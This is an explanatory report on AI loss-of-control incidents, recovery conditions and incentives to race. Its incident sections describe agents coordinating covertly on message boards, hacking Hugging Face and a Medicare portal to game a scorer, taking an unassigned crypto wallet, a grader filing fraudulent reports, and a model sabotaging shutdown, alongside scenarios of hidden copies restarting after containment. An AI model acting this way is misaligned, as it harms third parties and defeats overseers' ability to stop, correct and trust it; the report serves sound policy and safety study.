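# Recoverable AI loss-of-control incidents and the incentive to keep racing

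## Why does it matter whether an AI failure can be recovered from?

An AI loss of control occurs when human oversight fails to constrain an AI system acting on its own. Writers on the subject have mostly considered the worst case, in which a system far more capable than people takes over permanently. That case also underlies one of the main arguments against an international race to build advanced AI. If nobody can control the system that the winning state builds, that state loses along with everyone else, so no state has a reason to hurry.

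The argument gets weaker if the world can survive and reverse the early failures. A government that expects failure to cause a very bad month may accept a risk that it would refuse if it expected failure to end the country. Governments also face political pressure to accept it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote US President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though they doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. Racing here means developing or deploying more capable AI faster than one would without a rival, and less safely.

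### The terms

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes two causes. Developers may give the system a goal that only approximates what they want, or the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

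Nobody lost control of anything in that experiment. *Loss of control* requires that people fail to constrain the system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) includes failures caused by malfunction as well as misalignment. Its everyday example is a coding agent that deleted a company's entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing.

Whether the database deletion counts as loss of control depends on the definition, and definitions differ on recovery. The deletion meets the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It does not meet the one in the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", because stopping the agent was easy. The 2026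 edition requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", and it was using this strict definition when it concluded in February 2026 that current systems posed no immediate loss-of-control risk. The looser EU definition is the useful one for thinking about races, because a definition that requires irreversibility excludes recoverable incidents.

Loss of control can also happen more slowly, when people hand over important decisions to AI systems because competitors do or because they trust the results. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists this as passive loss of control. The argument about racing mostly concerns the active form, in which a system gets around human oversight or works against it.

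A *recoverable incident* is a loss of control after which people regain control and can still choose what happens next, however large the damage. Suppose an AI system causes blackouts across the United States, a scenario from the literature that Stix and colleagues reviewed. People die and money is lost, but the incident is recoverable if engineers can isolate the system and Congress can still decide whether anyone may run another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to define it this way. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose it at a lower level, such as the running of a grid, while keeping it at a higher one.

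A *terminal failure* is a loss of control that people cannot reverse. Extinction is the obvious case, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that an irreversible loss could also leave humanity alive but completely marginalised, indefinitely. If an AI system ran the world's economy and armies and nobody could remove it, the failure would be terminal even if everyone were well fed.

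Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to put a dollar figure on. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The other eight end in harms such as blackouts, engineered pandemics and war, which the researchers class as "bounded", meaning very damaging and hard to contain, but possible to contain. Because these are counts of scenarios that authors have imagined, they can't be used to estimate likelihood. The researchers also plotted each scenario by severity and by persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but they used the same dollar figure for both. A catastrophe that killed millions but stopped when someone cut the power would therefore look persistent on their chart, even though it was easy to interrupt.

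A *warning shot* is a recoverable incident that gives visible evidence of a larger danger. The essay *preparing for a warning shot* defines it in nearly the same way, as "a non-existential public display of misalignment". The obvious candidate is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An incident can be a warning shot even if nobody heeds it, and some observers may see it as just a software bug that has already been fixed.

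### The no-winner argument

The no-winner argument holds that a race to advanced AI has no winner if nobody can control the system at the end of it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give a careful version. They write about artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they take no position on how likely anyone is to lose control of one. Their method is to accept what advocates of racing already believe and show that it counts against racing. The part that concerns control goes roughly like this:

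1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to undermine even a rival's nuclear deterrent.
2. States understand this, and they care above all about their own survival.
3. Racing raises the chance that the builder loses control of the system.
4. If the builder loses control, every state loses everything, the builder included.
5. So a state that puts survival first should prefer that nobody build superintelligence, provided it can trust its rivals to hold back too.

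Advocates of racing themselves assert the first two premises. A state's *first-mover advantage* is what it gains by beating its rival in the AI race, and if that advantage weren't large, there would be little reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman give two reasons for the third premise. The first is that a decisive advantage requires a very fast jump in capability, because with gradual progress other states would keep pace, or would see the result coming and intervene. Control is hardest during such a jump, since methods that worked on a weaker system may fail on a far stronger one, and there is little time to invent new ones. The second is that competition draws people and money away from control research. Rendall and colleagues add that a race encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety.

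The fourth premise depends on the first. A system that could overwhelm the armed forces of every great power would threaten its builder too as soon as it stopped obeying. The harm from such a failure is *shared*, meaning that it falls on every state, whereas *private* harm falls on the state or company whose system failed.

Recoverable incidents cast doubt on this fourth premise, which goes straight from "alignment fails" to "everyone loses everything". The misaligned system may be too weak to do lasting harm or too clumsy to hide what it is doing, or its operators may notice and shut it down. If most failures on the way to superintelligence are like that, a state that races is risking setbacks, some of them private, and it may reasonably ask whether the prize is worth them. Premise 3 can still be true in such a world, since racing would cause more failures, but each would be less harmful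 than the argument implies.

Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that if people can defeat a rogue system, a rival state could presumably defeat an obedient one of the same strength, so the advantage would not be decisive. Gradual progress makes failures survivable, but it also reduces the advantage of winning the race. This follows fairly directly from what Katzke and Futerman say about gradual progress, and it means that a government cannot assume both that failures will be mild and that its system will be a decisive weapon.

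This reply is incomplete, though, because the builder controls the data centres and the power supply and its rival does not. The builder might therefore be able to stop a system that a rival in Beijing could not. Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy to think that people could shut down a superintelligence, since it could spread copies of itself or talk its operators out of doing so. They are probably right about superintelligence, but their point has less force for the weaker systems that come earlier. So the no-winner argument looks strongest for the system at the end of the race and weakest for those built along the way, and a state deciding whether to race this year is deciding about both.

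Besides loss of control, *The Manhattan Trap* describes the danger that a rival would go to war to stop the project and the danger that whoever commanded a successful project could overthrow democracy at home. Both dangers would be just as large if AI failures turned out to be recoverable.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Much of the dispute about racing is over which of two simple games the states are playing. In both games, two states each choose whether to race or hold back.

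If the AI race is a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out how each side ranks the outcomes on this view, from best to worst: racing alone, nobody racing, both racing, and holding back alone. Inspections alone cannot prevent a race in this situation, because a state that knew for certain that its rival had stopped would race.

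In a *stag hunt*, each side does best to show restraint if it trusts the other to do the same, and to race if it does not. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and believe that superintelligence presents one. The game has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a mutual race, which is worse. Verification helps a great deal, because a state that believes its rival has stopped no longer wants to race. It need not be perfect, because the more both sides prefer restraint to a race, the less confidence each needs that the other is complying.

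A stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma differ in what a state would do if it knew that its rival had stopped. Going ahead alone brings victory if the AI system stays under control and ruin if it does not. When failure is permanent, even a modest chance of it can make going ahead not worth the risk, and the game is a stag hunt. If failure would do little enough damage, going ahead becomes attractive again and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. How likely ruin must be before the game switches depends on how bad ruin would be compared with how good winning would be. Fear of losing to the rival does not affect this threshold, because the rival has already stopped.

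*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the prisoner's dilemma with a shorter argument. It treats domination by a rival as an immediate risk and misalignment as a later one, and it models a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any state that pauses for safety while its rival continues then becomes less secure, so both cut safety to the minimum. But this formula has no term for the harm that a state's own system might do to it, and omitting that harm more or less guarantees a prisoner's dilemma. The model may well describe how some governments think, but it cannot show that they are right, because that depends largely on how bad the failures would be.

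### Three questions that come apart

One technical question is whether early AI failures are more likely to be survivable than terminal. According to *preparing for a warning shot*, early arguments about AI safety often assumed that the world would go quickly from "seems fine" to "we lose", with no meaningful warning. The essay finds that assumption weaker now, partly because AI abilities have turned out to be so uneven.

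Even if early failures are survivable, expecting to survive them may not make racing rational. A government could be confident of surviving the first ten failures and still fear the eleventh, which would involve a stronger system. Survivable failures also include disasters that no government would choose to live through.

States may keep racing after an incident, even when racing is a mistake. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10% chance that building superintelligence would end in a loss of control threatening human survival. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not, and it considers that outcome equally bad, whether it leads to Chinese dominance or a Chinese loss of control, so it decides to build. If the Chinese government reasons the same way, both end up in a race that neither wanted. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic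 Risk* (2025) models such a race and predicts that a "Chernobyl moment" for AI would change little unless it altered what each side stands to gain or lose, and that it would speed up the race if the two sides held certain beliefs.

Frightened voters might also force a pause that weighing the risks and benefits would not support. The relevant outcome is a *slowdown*, meaning a measurable delay in training or deploying more capable models, because a government can respond to an incident with hearings, new audit rules and a safety institute while its companies train the next model on schedule.

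## What makes a loss of control recoverable?

Whether people can recover from a loss of control depends on how capable the AI system is, where they have deployed it and what they prepared beforehand. Recovery can be possible even after enormous damage, and a lack of visible harm at the start doesn't rule out a terminal failure.

To recover from a loss of control, people must notice the failure, identify its source, stop the system everywhere it runs, manage without it while it is off, and repair the damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) accepts that switching an AI off often works, but says this depends on people recognising the danger in time, tracing it to machines they can reach, and interrupting it without creating a worse hazard. A shutdown also does not undo harm already done.

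Sienicki and Sienicki keep the chance of a catastrophe apart from the chance of recovering from one:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given a catastrophe) + P(permanent loss with no catastrophe)

They don't estimate any of these numbers, but the formula helps readers avoid mistaking a higher share of recoverable catastrophes for greater safety. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 possible futures contain an AI catastrophe, and 90 of those catastrophes are recoverable while 10 are permanent. A new safeguard then prevents 60 of the catastrophes, including two permanent ones. Only 80% of the remaining 40 are recoverable, yet the world is safer. The recoverable share can therefore rise or fall along with the danger.

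### Noticing the failure and finding its source

At present, most warning of a loss of control would have to come from the company that built the system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few outside checks. A model may behave differently in a test than in use. Developers also have no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so even an incident that someone notices may not reach anyone who can act on it.

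Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose a scale of this kind. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, they borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks, which is to list the signs in advance and then watch for them. They list seven:

- scheming
- deception
- manipulation
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
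- gradual drift in a system's behaviour
- goal misgeneralisation, the fault of the agent that ran to where the coin used to be

The warning levels run from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the signs appear only in research, at Level 2 isolated cases occur in real use, and at Level 3 the cases form a pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

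In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. The criteria don't track reversibility very closely. Widespread, harmful deception by a chatbot would count towards Level 4 even if a software update could fix it overnight. The scale also classes a failure as irreversible once only destructive measures would end it. Destroying a data centre is drastic, but if people can still decide afterwards whether to build another, they have recovered. The scale is probably most useful as a reason to act early, since Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the systems involved may already be in wide use. RAND's report recommends that governments agree on criteria, and the Institute has drafted some, though it leaves detailed countermeasures to later publications.

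Once people have noticed a failure, they have to work out what is causing it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which officials, former officials and analysts played the US president's security advisers during a deadly cyberattack of unknown origin. If China was responsible, the players wanted to act against it in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both, so a wrong guess might turn a recoverable AI incident into a war. Some steps, such as isolating suspect data centres, made sense whatever the cause.

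There may also be no single system at fault. Several systems can each work as their designers intended and still cause harm together, as trading programs do when they trigger one another's trades in a market crash.

### Stopping the system everywhere it runs

The most obvious way to stop an escaped AI system is to cut its electricity, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do so fast enough. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They might not know where the system was running, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres going after they lost their grid connection. For this method, the paper's conclusion is nearly the opposite of President Trump's statement, quoted in *The scramble to build AI kill switches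 before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026), that we "always have something to stop them".

Colgan and colleagues expect demand for a power cut to be highest when a system is moderately dangerous and runs on hardware that officials can identify. A system that has spread is much harder to stop. If it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, nobody can recall the copies. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior German, Dutch and French officials in which such a model was introduced halfway through. Its arrival removed the leverage that the officials had held over the developer of the first model.

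The system may also resist being shut down. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions made sabotage less common but did not eliminate it in every model.

Even a successful shutdown may not last. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops a system from acting, from neutralisation, which ensures it cannot return. He imagines a system that hides copies of itself across people's phones and computers, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when governments are reported to be reconnecting the networks. The restarted system would probably run slowly, and spreading the copies would require stolen credentials and long planning. But a government that reconnected everything after a quiet month could face the same system again. Replacing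 all the suspect hardware would almost certainly prevent this, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would pay for it unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival.

### Managing without it and repairing the damage

An organisation can have the legal and technical power to switch a system off and still not dare to use it. If a hospital has no other way to schedule operations, its managers will look for reasons to leave the system running. McEachran (2026) warns companies in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a kill switch could disrupt daily work around the world and that they need a plan for it. A backup helps only if it doesn't share the fault, so two hospitals that agree to cover for each other gain little if both run the same model.

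This preparation also affects the decision to shut down. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order an emergency shutdown if they expect the harm it causes to be manageable. If so, stocks of food and medicine would make rogue AI easier to stop.

The last condition is that the damage must be repairable. An engineered virus keeps spreading after someone turns off the AI that designed it, and cascading power and communications failures can continue with no AI involved. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a society may keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to organise them because the same failure disabled the phones. Repair need not restore everything, but Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery inadequate if it rebuilt the infrastructure but left power concentrated in a few hands.

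### Extremely costly or impossible

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible". Gruetzemacher's taxonomy builds on this distinction and divides the first kind, which needs a response plan, by cause. In an *accidental* loss of control, systems interact too fast or people depend on them too much, but nothing is working against the response. The remedy is a circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off like those that halt a falling stock market, which people can reset once they understand the problem. In an *adversarial* loss of control, an AI system deliberately undermines human control and will adapt to whatever people do. The remedy is escalation, in which officials authorise each step and keep it in place until they are confident that the threat has gone.

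He then sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they shut down.

| | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no serious limits on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, deploying another AI against it |
| Class 1: substantial limits | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks and data centres, with international help |
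| Class 2: widespread shutdown | Shutdowns across many countries at once | Cutting power and production, and accepting catastrophic harm |

On this view, a measure is worth taking roughly when the incident threatens as much damage as the measure would cause. For Class 2 that threshold is very high, because such a shutdown would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

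Gruetzemacher proposes no response to the impossible cases, because by definition none would work. He wants people to act beforehand so that those cases become merely costly. For example, robots could stop working unless computers under human control regularly renewed their permission, with the check built into the hardware so that no software could skip it. Power stations could keep a physical off switch that nobody can override remotely. He would rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence could not get around, rather than try to outsmart it.

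This is the clearest argument that recoverability is not fixed, since better switches could make an otherwise unstoppable AI system stoppable. One weakness is that a system that cannot break a lock may persuade someone to open it, and Gruetzemacher's main answer to persuasion is tighter regulation of dangerous technologies such as genetic engineering. Another is that his framework leaves out detection and verification, although the choice of remedy depends on them. Officials who mistook an adversarial system for an accident might reset the circuit breaker and let the system out again. He calls resilience politically tractable compared with slowing AI development. That seems optimistic for measures such as a hardware lock on every robot, and he concedes that it is unclear which organisation could manage the work.

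Stix and colleagues start earlier, with what people allow a system to do. They recommend giving it only the tools and permissions its task requires, and checking whether its failure could spread to other systems. These steps don't require knowing whether the system is aligned, which nobody can yet measure reliably. The steps also cover plain malfunctions, which Stix and colleagues expect to continue even if someone solves alignment.

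### Emergency plans

Most current rules help governments learn of an incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) compares their reporting deadlines. The European Union's code of practice gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California allows 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. These deadlines suit a failure that unfolds over weeks, but they would be of little use against a system that could copy itself to another country in a few hours.

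China has the most complete plan on paper. Its emergency law divides disaster management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and official guidelines from September 2025 apply all four phases to generative AI. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on prevention and monitoring. They want developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures that they will take if a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability, and they compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

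Preparations for containing an AI system after a loss of control are scarce. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures and prepare rapid containment measures. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies drawing up contingency plans. In November 2026, California and members of Congress proposed emergency shutdown powers, but Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the proposals do not define what would trigger a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues similarly argue that current policy proposals settle who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to stop it.

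### Two invented cases

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers, and the agent, which has no internet access, starts deleting records of its own mistakes. An engineer notices because a separate machine, which the agent cannot alter, keeps a second set of records. The agent is obviously the source, and the company can disconnect every server in the building. Customers go without the service for three days while staff restore a backup from before the trouble began. The company may lose a lot of money, but the incident meets all five conditions for recovery.

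A loss of control could become much harder to recover from if the agent had internet access and a stolen password, because it might copy itself to rented servers abroad. Gruetzemacher uses the term "self-exfiltration window" for the short period after such an escape when a capable system has not yet built up spare copies. During those hours, people could still catch it with fairly little effort.

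Suppose hospitals, banks and armies all rely on one AI system to allocate beds, approve payments and plan supplies. It begins to favour decisions that make people rely on it more. Each hospital and bank sees a few odd recommendations, and none has reason to think the others see them too. Once somebody notices the pattern, the provider could turn the system off in a minute. But it stays on because payments would stop, the staff who knew the old procedures have retired, and no general wants to lose the supply system during a stand-off with a rival.

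The agent at the software company may have done more damage by then than the system everyone depends on. The system's failure is still much harder to recover from, mainly because of choices people made before anything went wrong. If the hospitals had kept paper procedures and practised them every few months, shutting the system down would have been unpleasant but possible.

### Slow loss through dependence

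The second case could also happen without any fault. Gruetzemacher calls this passive kind of loss *slow capture*. Over the years, people lose the skills to replace the AI systems they rely on, and oversight weakens. There may never be an incident to investigate. In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, this is the permanent loss that occurs without a catastrophe, so anyone who counts only disasters will miss it.

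Slow capture fails the first condition because nobody notices a failure to respond to. It also fits badly in Gruetzemacher's own scheme, in which he classes it as accidental loss of control and recommends circuit breakers. Circuit breakers trip when something moves too fast, so slow capture would not trigger them. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest a better test: whether people could take a task back from the AI in practice, not just in law. An organisation can test this by switching the system off for a day.

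Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compare slow loss to the history of the Soviet Union, whose citizens gradually gave up control to a party that came to exist mainly to preserve itself. The comparison is useful but less bleak than they may intend, because the Soviet Union eventually collapsed, so a slow loss of control can be reversible even after decades. But the Soviet state needed people to run it, and they could stop cooperating, whereas a state that ran on AI would need them less.

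### Recoverable for one country, ruinous for another

Chin and colleagues point out that control is relative, so one group can keep it in a situation where another has lost it. Recovery is relative too. Suppose an American company's AI system handles payments in the United States and in a small country that imports most of its food. The system fails, and the US government orders it shut down without giving the small country a say. American banks switch to an older system within a week. The small country has no older system, so it cannot pay for its imports.

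Countries share only part of the harm from such a failure, so one may recover when another does not. The United States, for example, might recover, and its government might reasonably call the incident a brief setback, while a poorer country never recovered. A country that had barely adopted AI could also come through a failure that crippled a richer one.

Countries also depend on one another to stop the system. Gruetzemacher notes that no single nation could manage a major incident involving widely distributed AI unless other nations cooperated or it violated their sovereignty. If copies were running in Chinese data centres, the United States could ask China to shut them down or attack the data centres itself. Recovery might then depend less on the AI system than on whether the two governments were willing to talk to each other.

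## What have the loss-of-control incidents so far shown?

Several real losses of control became public in 2026. The best documented one began on July 8, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet. Over about twelve days, they broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face and into OpenAI's own research systems.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. To find out how dangerous a model could be, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to its customers' models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the trouble to a research model that the company never planned to release, and some to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public. OpenAI intended each agent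 to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible, and there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those 198 looked for help and found a way to leave messages for one another in a service they all used to install software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents using this improvised message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

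The agents were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer, not for the answers. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it and fail them for cheating. They hoped that data on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version didn't make this check, so the attack didn't raise their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and one described the attack in its reasoning as "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90% quickly joined in.

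Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and read over a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They looked mostly at events from July 7 to 13, so the account of what happened before and after comes largely from OpenAI.

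OpenAI's technical report lists several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run need not stop. On July 4 the agents crashed the shared service by overloading it. When OpenAI then discovered that they had gained administrator access, it rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. The people leading the response didn't realise that the board had existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, and the agents had a new board the next day.

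*Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring. The company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the end of the agents' access to July 13. To reconstruct what the agents had done, Hugging Face first tried leading commercial AI models, but the requests contained real attack code and the models' safety filters blocked them. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. The model helped with the recovery, although open-weight models also make it harder to recall a rogue system.

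When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. On July 19, an alarm at OpenAI flagged odd activity in its systems, and investigators found some stolen Hugging Face credentials. According to software developer Willison (2026), who reconstructed the events from an OpenAI presentation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it already had, because the attacker had used them. On July 21, OpenAI announced that it was responsible for the attack.

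The attack on Hugging Face ended only partly because of good defence. By the morning of July 12 it was already losing strength, because many of the agents' runs had finished, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the agents had found little that helped them with the scorer.

Inside OpenAI the agents continued until July 19, when they gained administrator access to a research cluster. That day, agents running on a different unreleased model also got back into the shared service using a key that earlier agents had left behind. This is a small real example of Gruetzemacher's distinction between containing a system and making sure that it cannot return. OpenAI stopped the tests, cut network connections and reported by July 23 that it had shut down the whole family of research models. On July 29 it found and shut down one more, so finding everything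 took more than a week even on the company's own computers.

The harm was modest. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories along with some internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models that users download. At OpenAI, the agents could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that a week's delay in noticing would have mattered far more at a bank or a hospital.

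OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly and restricted their internet access. It also paused some training. Whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing, OpenAI now monitors its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably right, but OpenAI had tuned the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is a poor guide to how well they would detect something new.

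Whether to call this a loss of control is partly a judgment call. The AI publication Transformer called it a textbook case, while OpenAI describes it as a "warning shot" showing that loss-of-control incidents are now possible. It meets the definition used here because the agents acted on their own for days, unconstrained by human oversight. It was also clearly recoverable.

### The Medicare breach

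On June 19, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, a single OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked the Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. OpenAI took much longer to disclose this incident than the Hugging Face attack.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and texts that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 it emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about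 the breach nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency, and about a month of that came after it had recorded the breach. The government then took more than a week to pass the information on internally. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files, read some program settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept lasting access. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might have been compromised.

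Nobody knew at the time that they had lost control of this agent, so nobody seems to have regained it. The run simply ended, and the outcome was fine, but that is no evidence about whether OpenAI or Services Australia could have stopped an agent that kept going.

### The cases that OpenAI has published

In May, OpenAI's agents turned a German wiki into another message board. Two outside researchers later found about 15,000 edits there by searching the internet, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. The site's administrator had been deleting the agents' pages in June, and eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes a backup page that one agent made to survive the deletions. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. In September, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that unnamed employees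 had told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

Shortly afterwards, on September 16, OpenAI published six cases along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework setting out which cases it would disclose. By mid-October the total had reached 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the 19 dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. The four cases it added that week had all happened in June, and it did not know about three of them until August or September.

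OpenAI marked two of those four as critical. In one, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its chain of thought contained repeated questions about whether this was ethical. The AI model grading the agent's work marked some of the resulting answers correct, and grading can make a behaviour more or less likely in future. In the other critical case, a model that was looking up public data ended up inside an organisation's internal systems.

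In another of the 19 cases, on June 26, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September. In the most recent case, on October 6, a model OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. OpenAI had already tightened its controls by then, so those changes have not ended the problem, but it found and published this case within days.

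### Nineteen incidents or tens of thousands?

In September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure comes from unnamed sources and covers any step by a leading model that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting around a safeguard, escaping a test environment or trying to avoid a monitor. It includes failed attempts and some tests in which the companies deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

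Even a low rate of misbehavior can produce a total like that. Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of one experiment. It had designed the experiment so that the model could finish the task only by escaping. Companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs, and at that rate 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts. Mills's figure is good evidence that models routinely misbehave under pressure, but not that there have been tens of thousands of Medicare breaches.

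Other sources count incidents differently. METR has a list of 44 incidents in which the big companies' agents did something their users did not want, escaped from a test environment or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The UK's AI Security Institute identified 19 events in its own hacking tests in which agents went outside the permitted networks. The match with OpenAI's 19 cases is a coincidence, and OpenAI says that only two of the institute's events involved one of its models. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the Hugging Face affair as a single incident. One could equally count it as 700 attacks, one for each agent that took part, or as 17,613 actions, Dubach's total from the daily figures.

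A rising number of incidents may mean that models are behaving worse, or that companies are running more tests, looking harder for problems or counting more minor ones. Comparing individual cases is more informative than counting them.

| Case | Who detected it | Delay in disclosure | Known harm | How control was regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face; OpenAI about a week later | 5 days for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's role | Stolen credentials, private code and some internal data | Hugging Face shut the agents out; OpenAI stopped the tests and shut down the models |
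| German wiki, from May | An OpenAI team; separately, two outside researchers | Over 3 months | About 15,000 unwanted edits | The administrator deleted pages |
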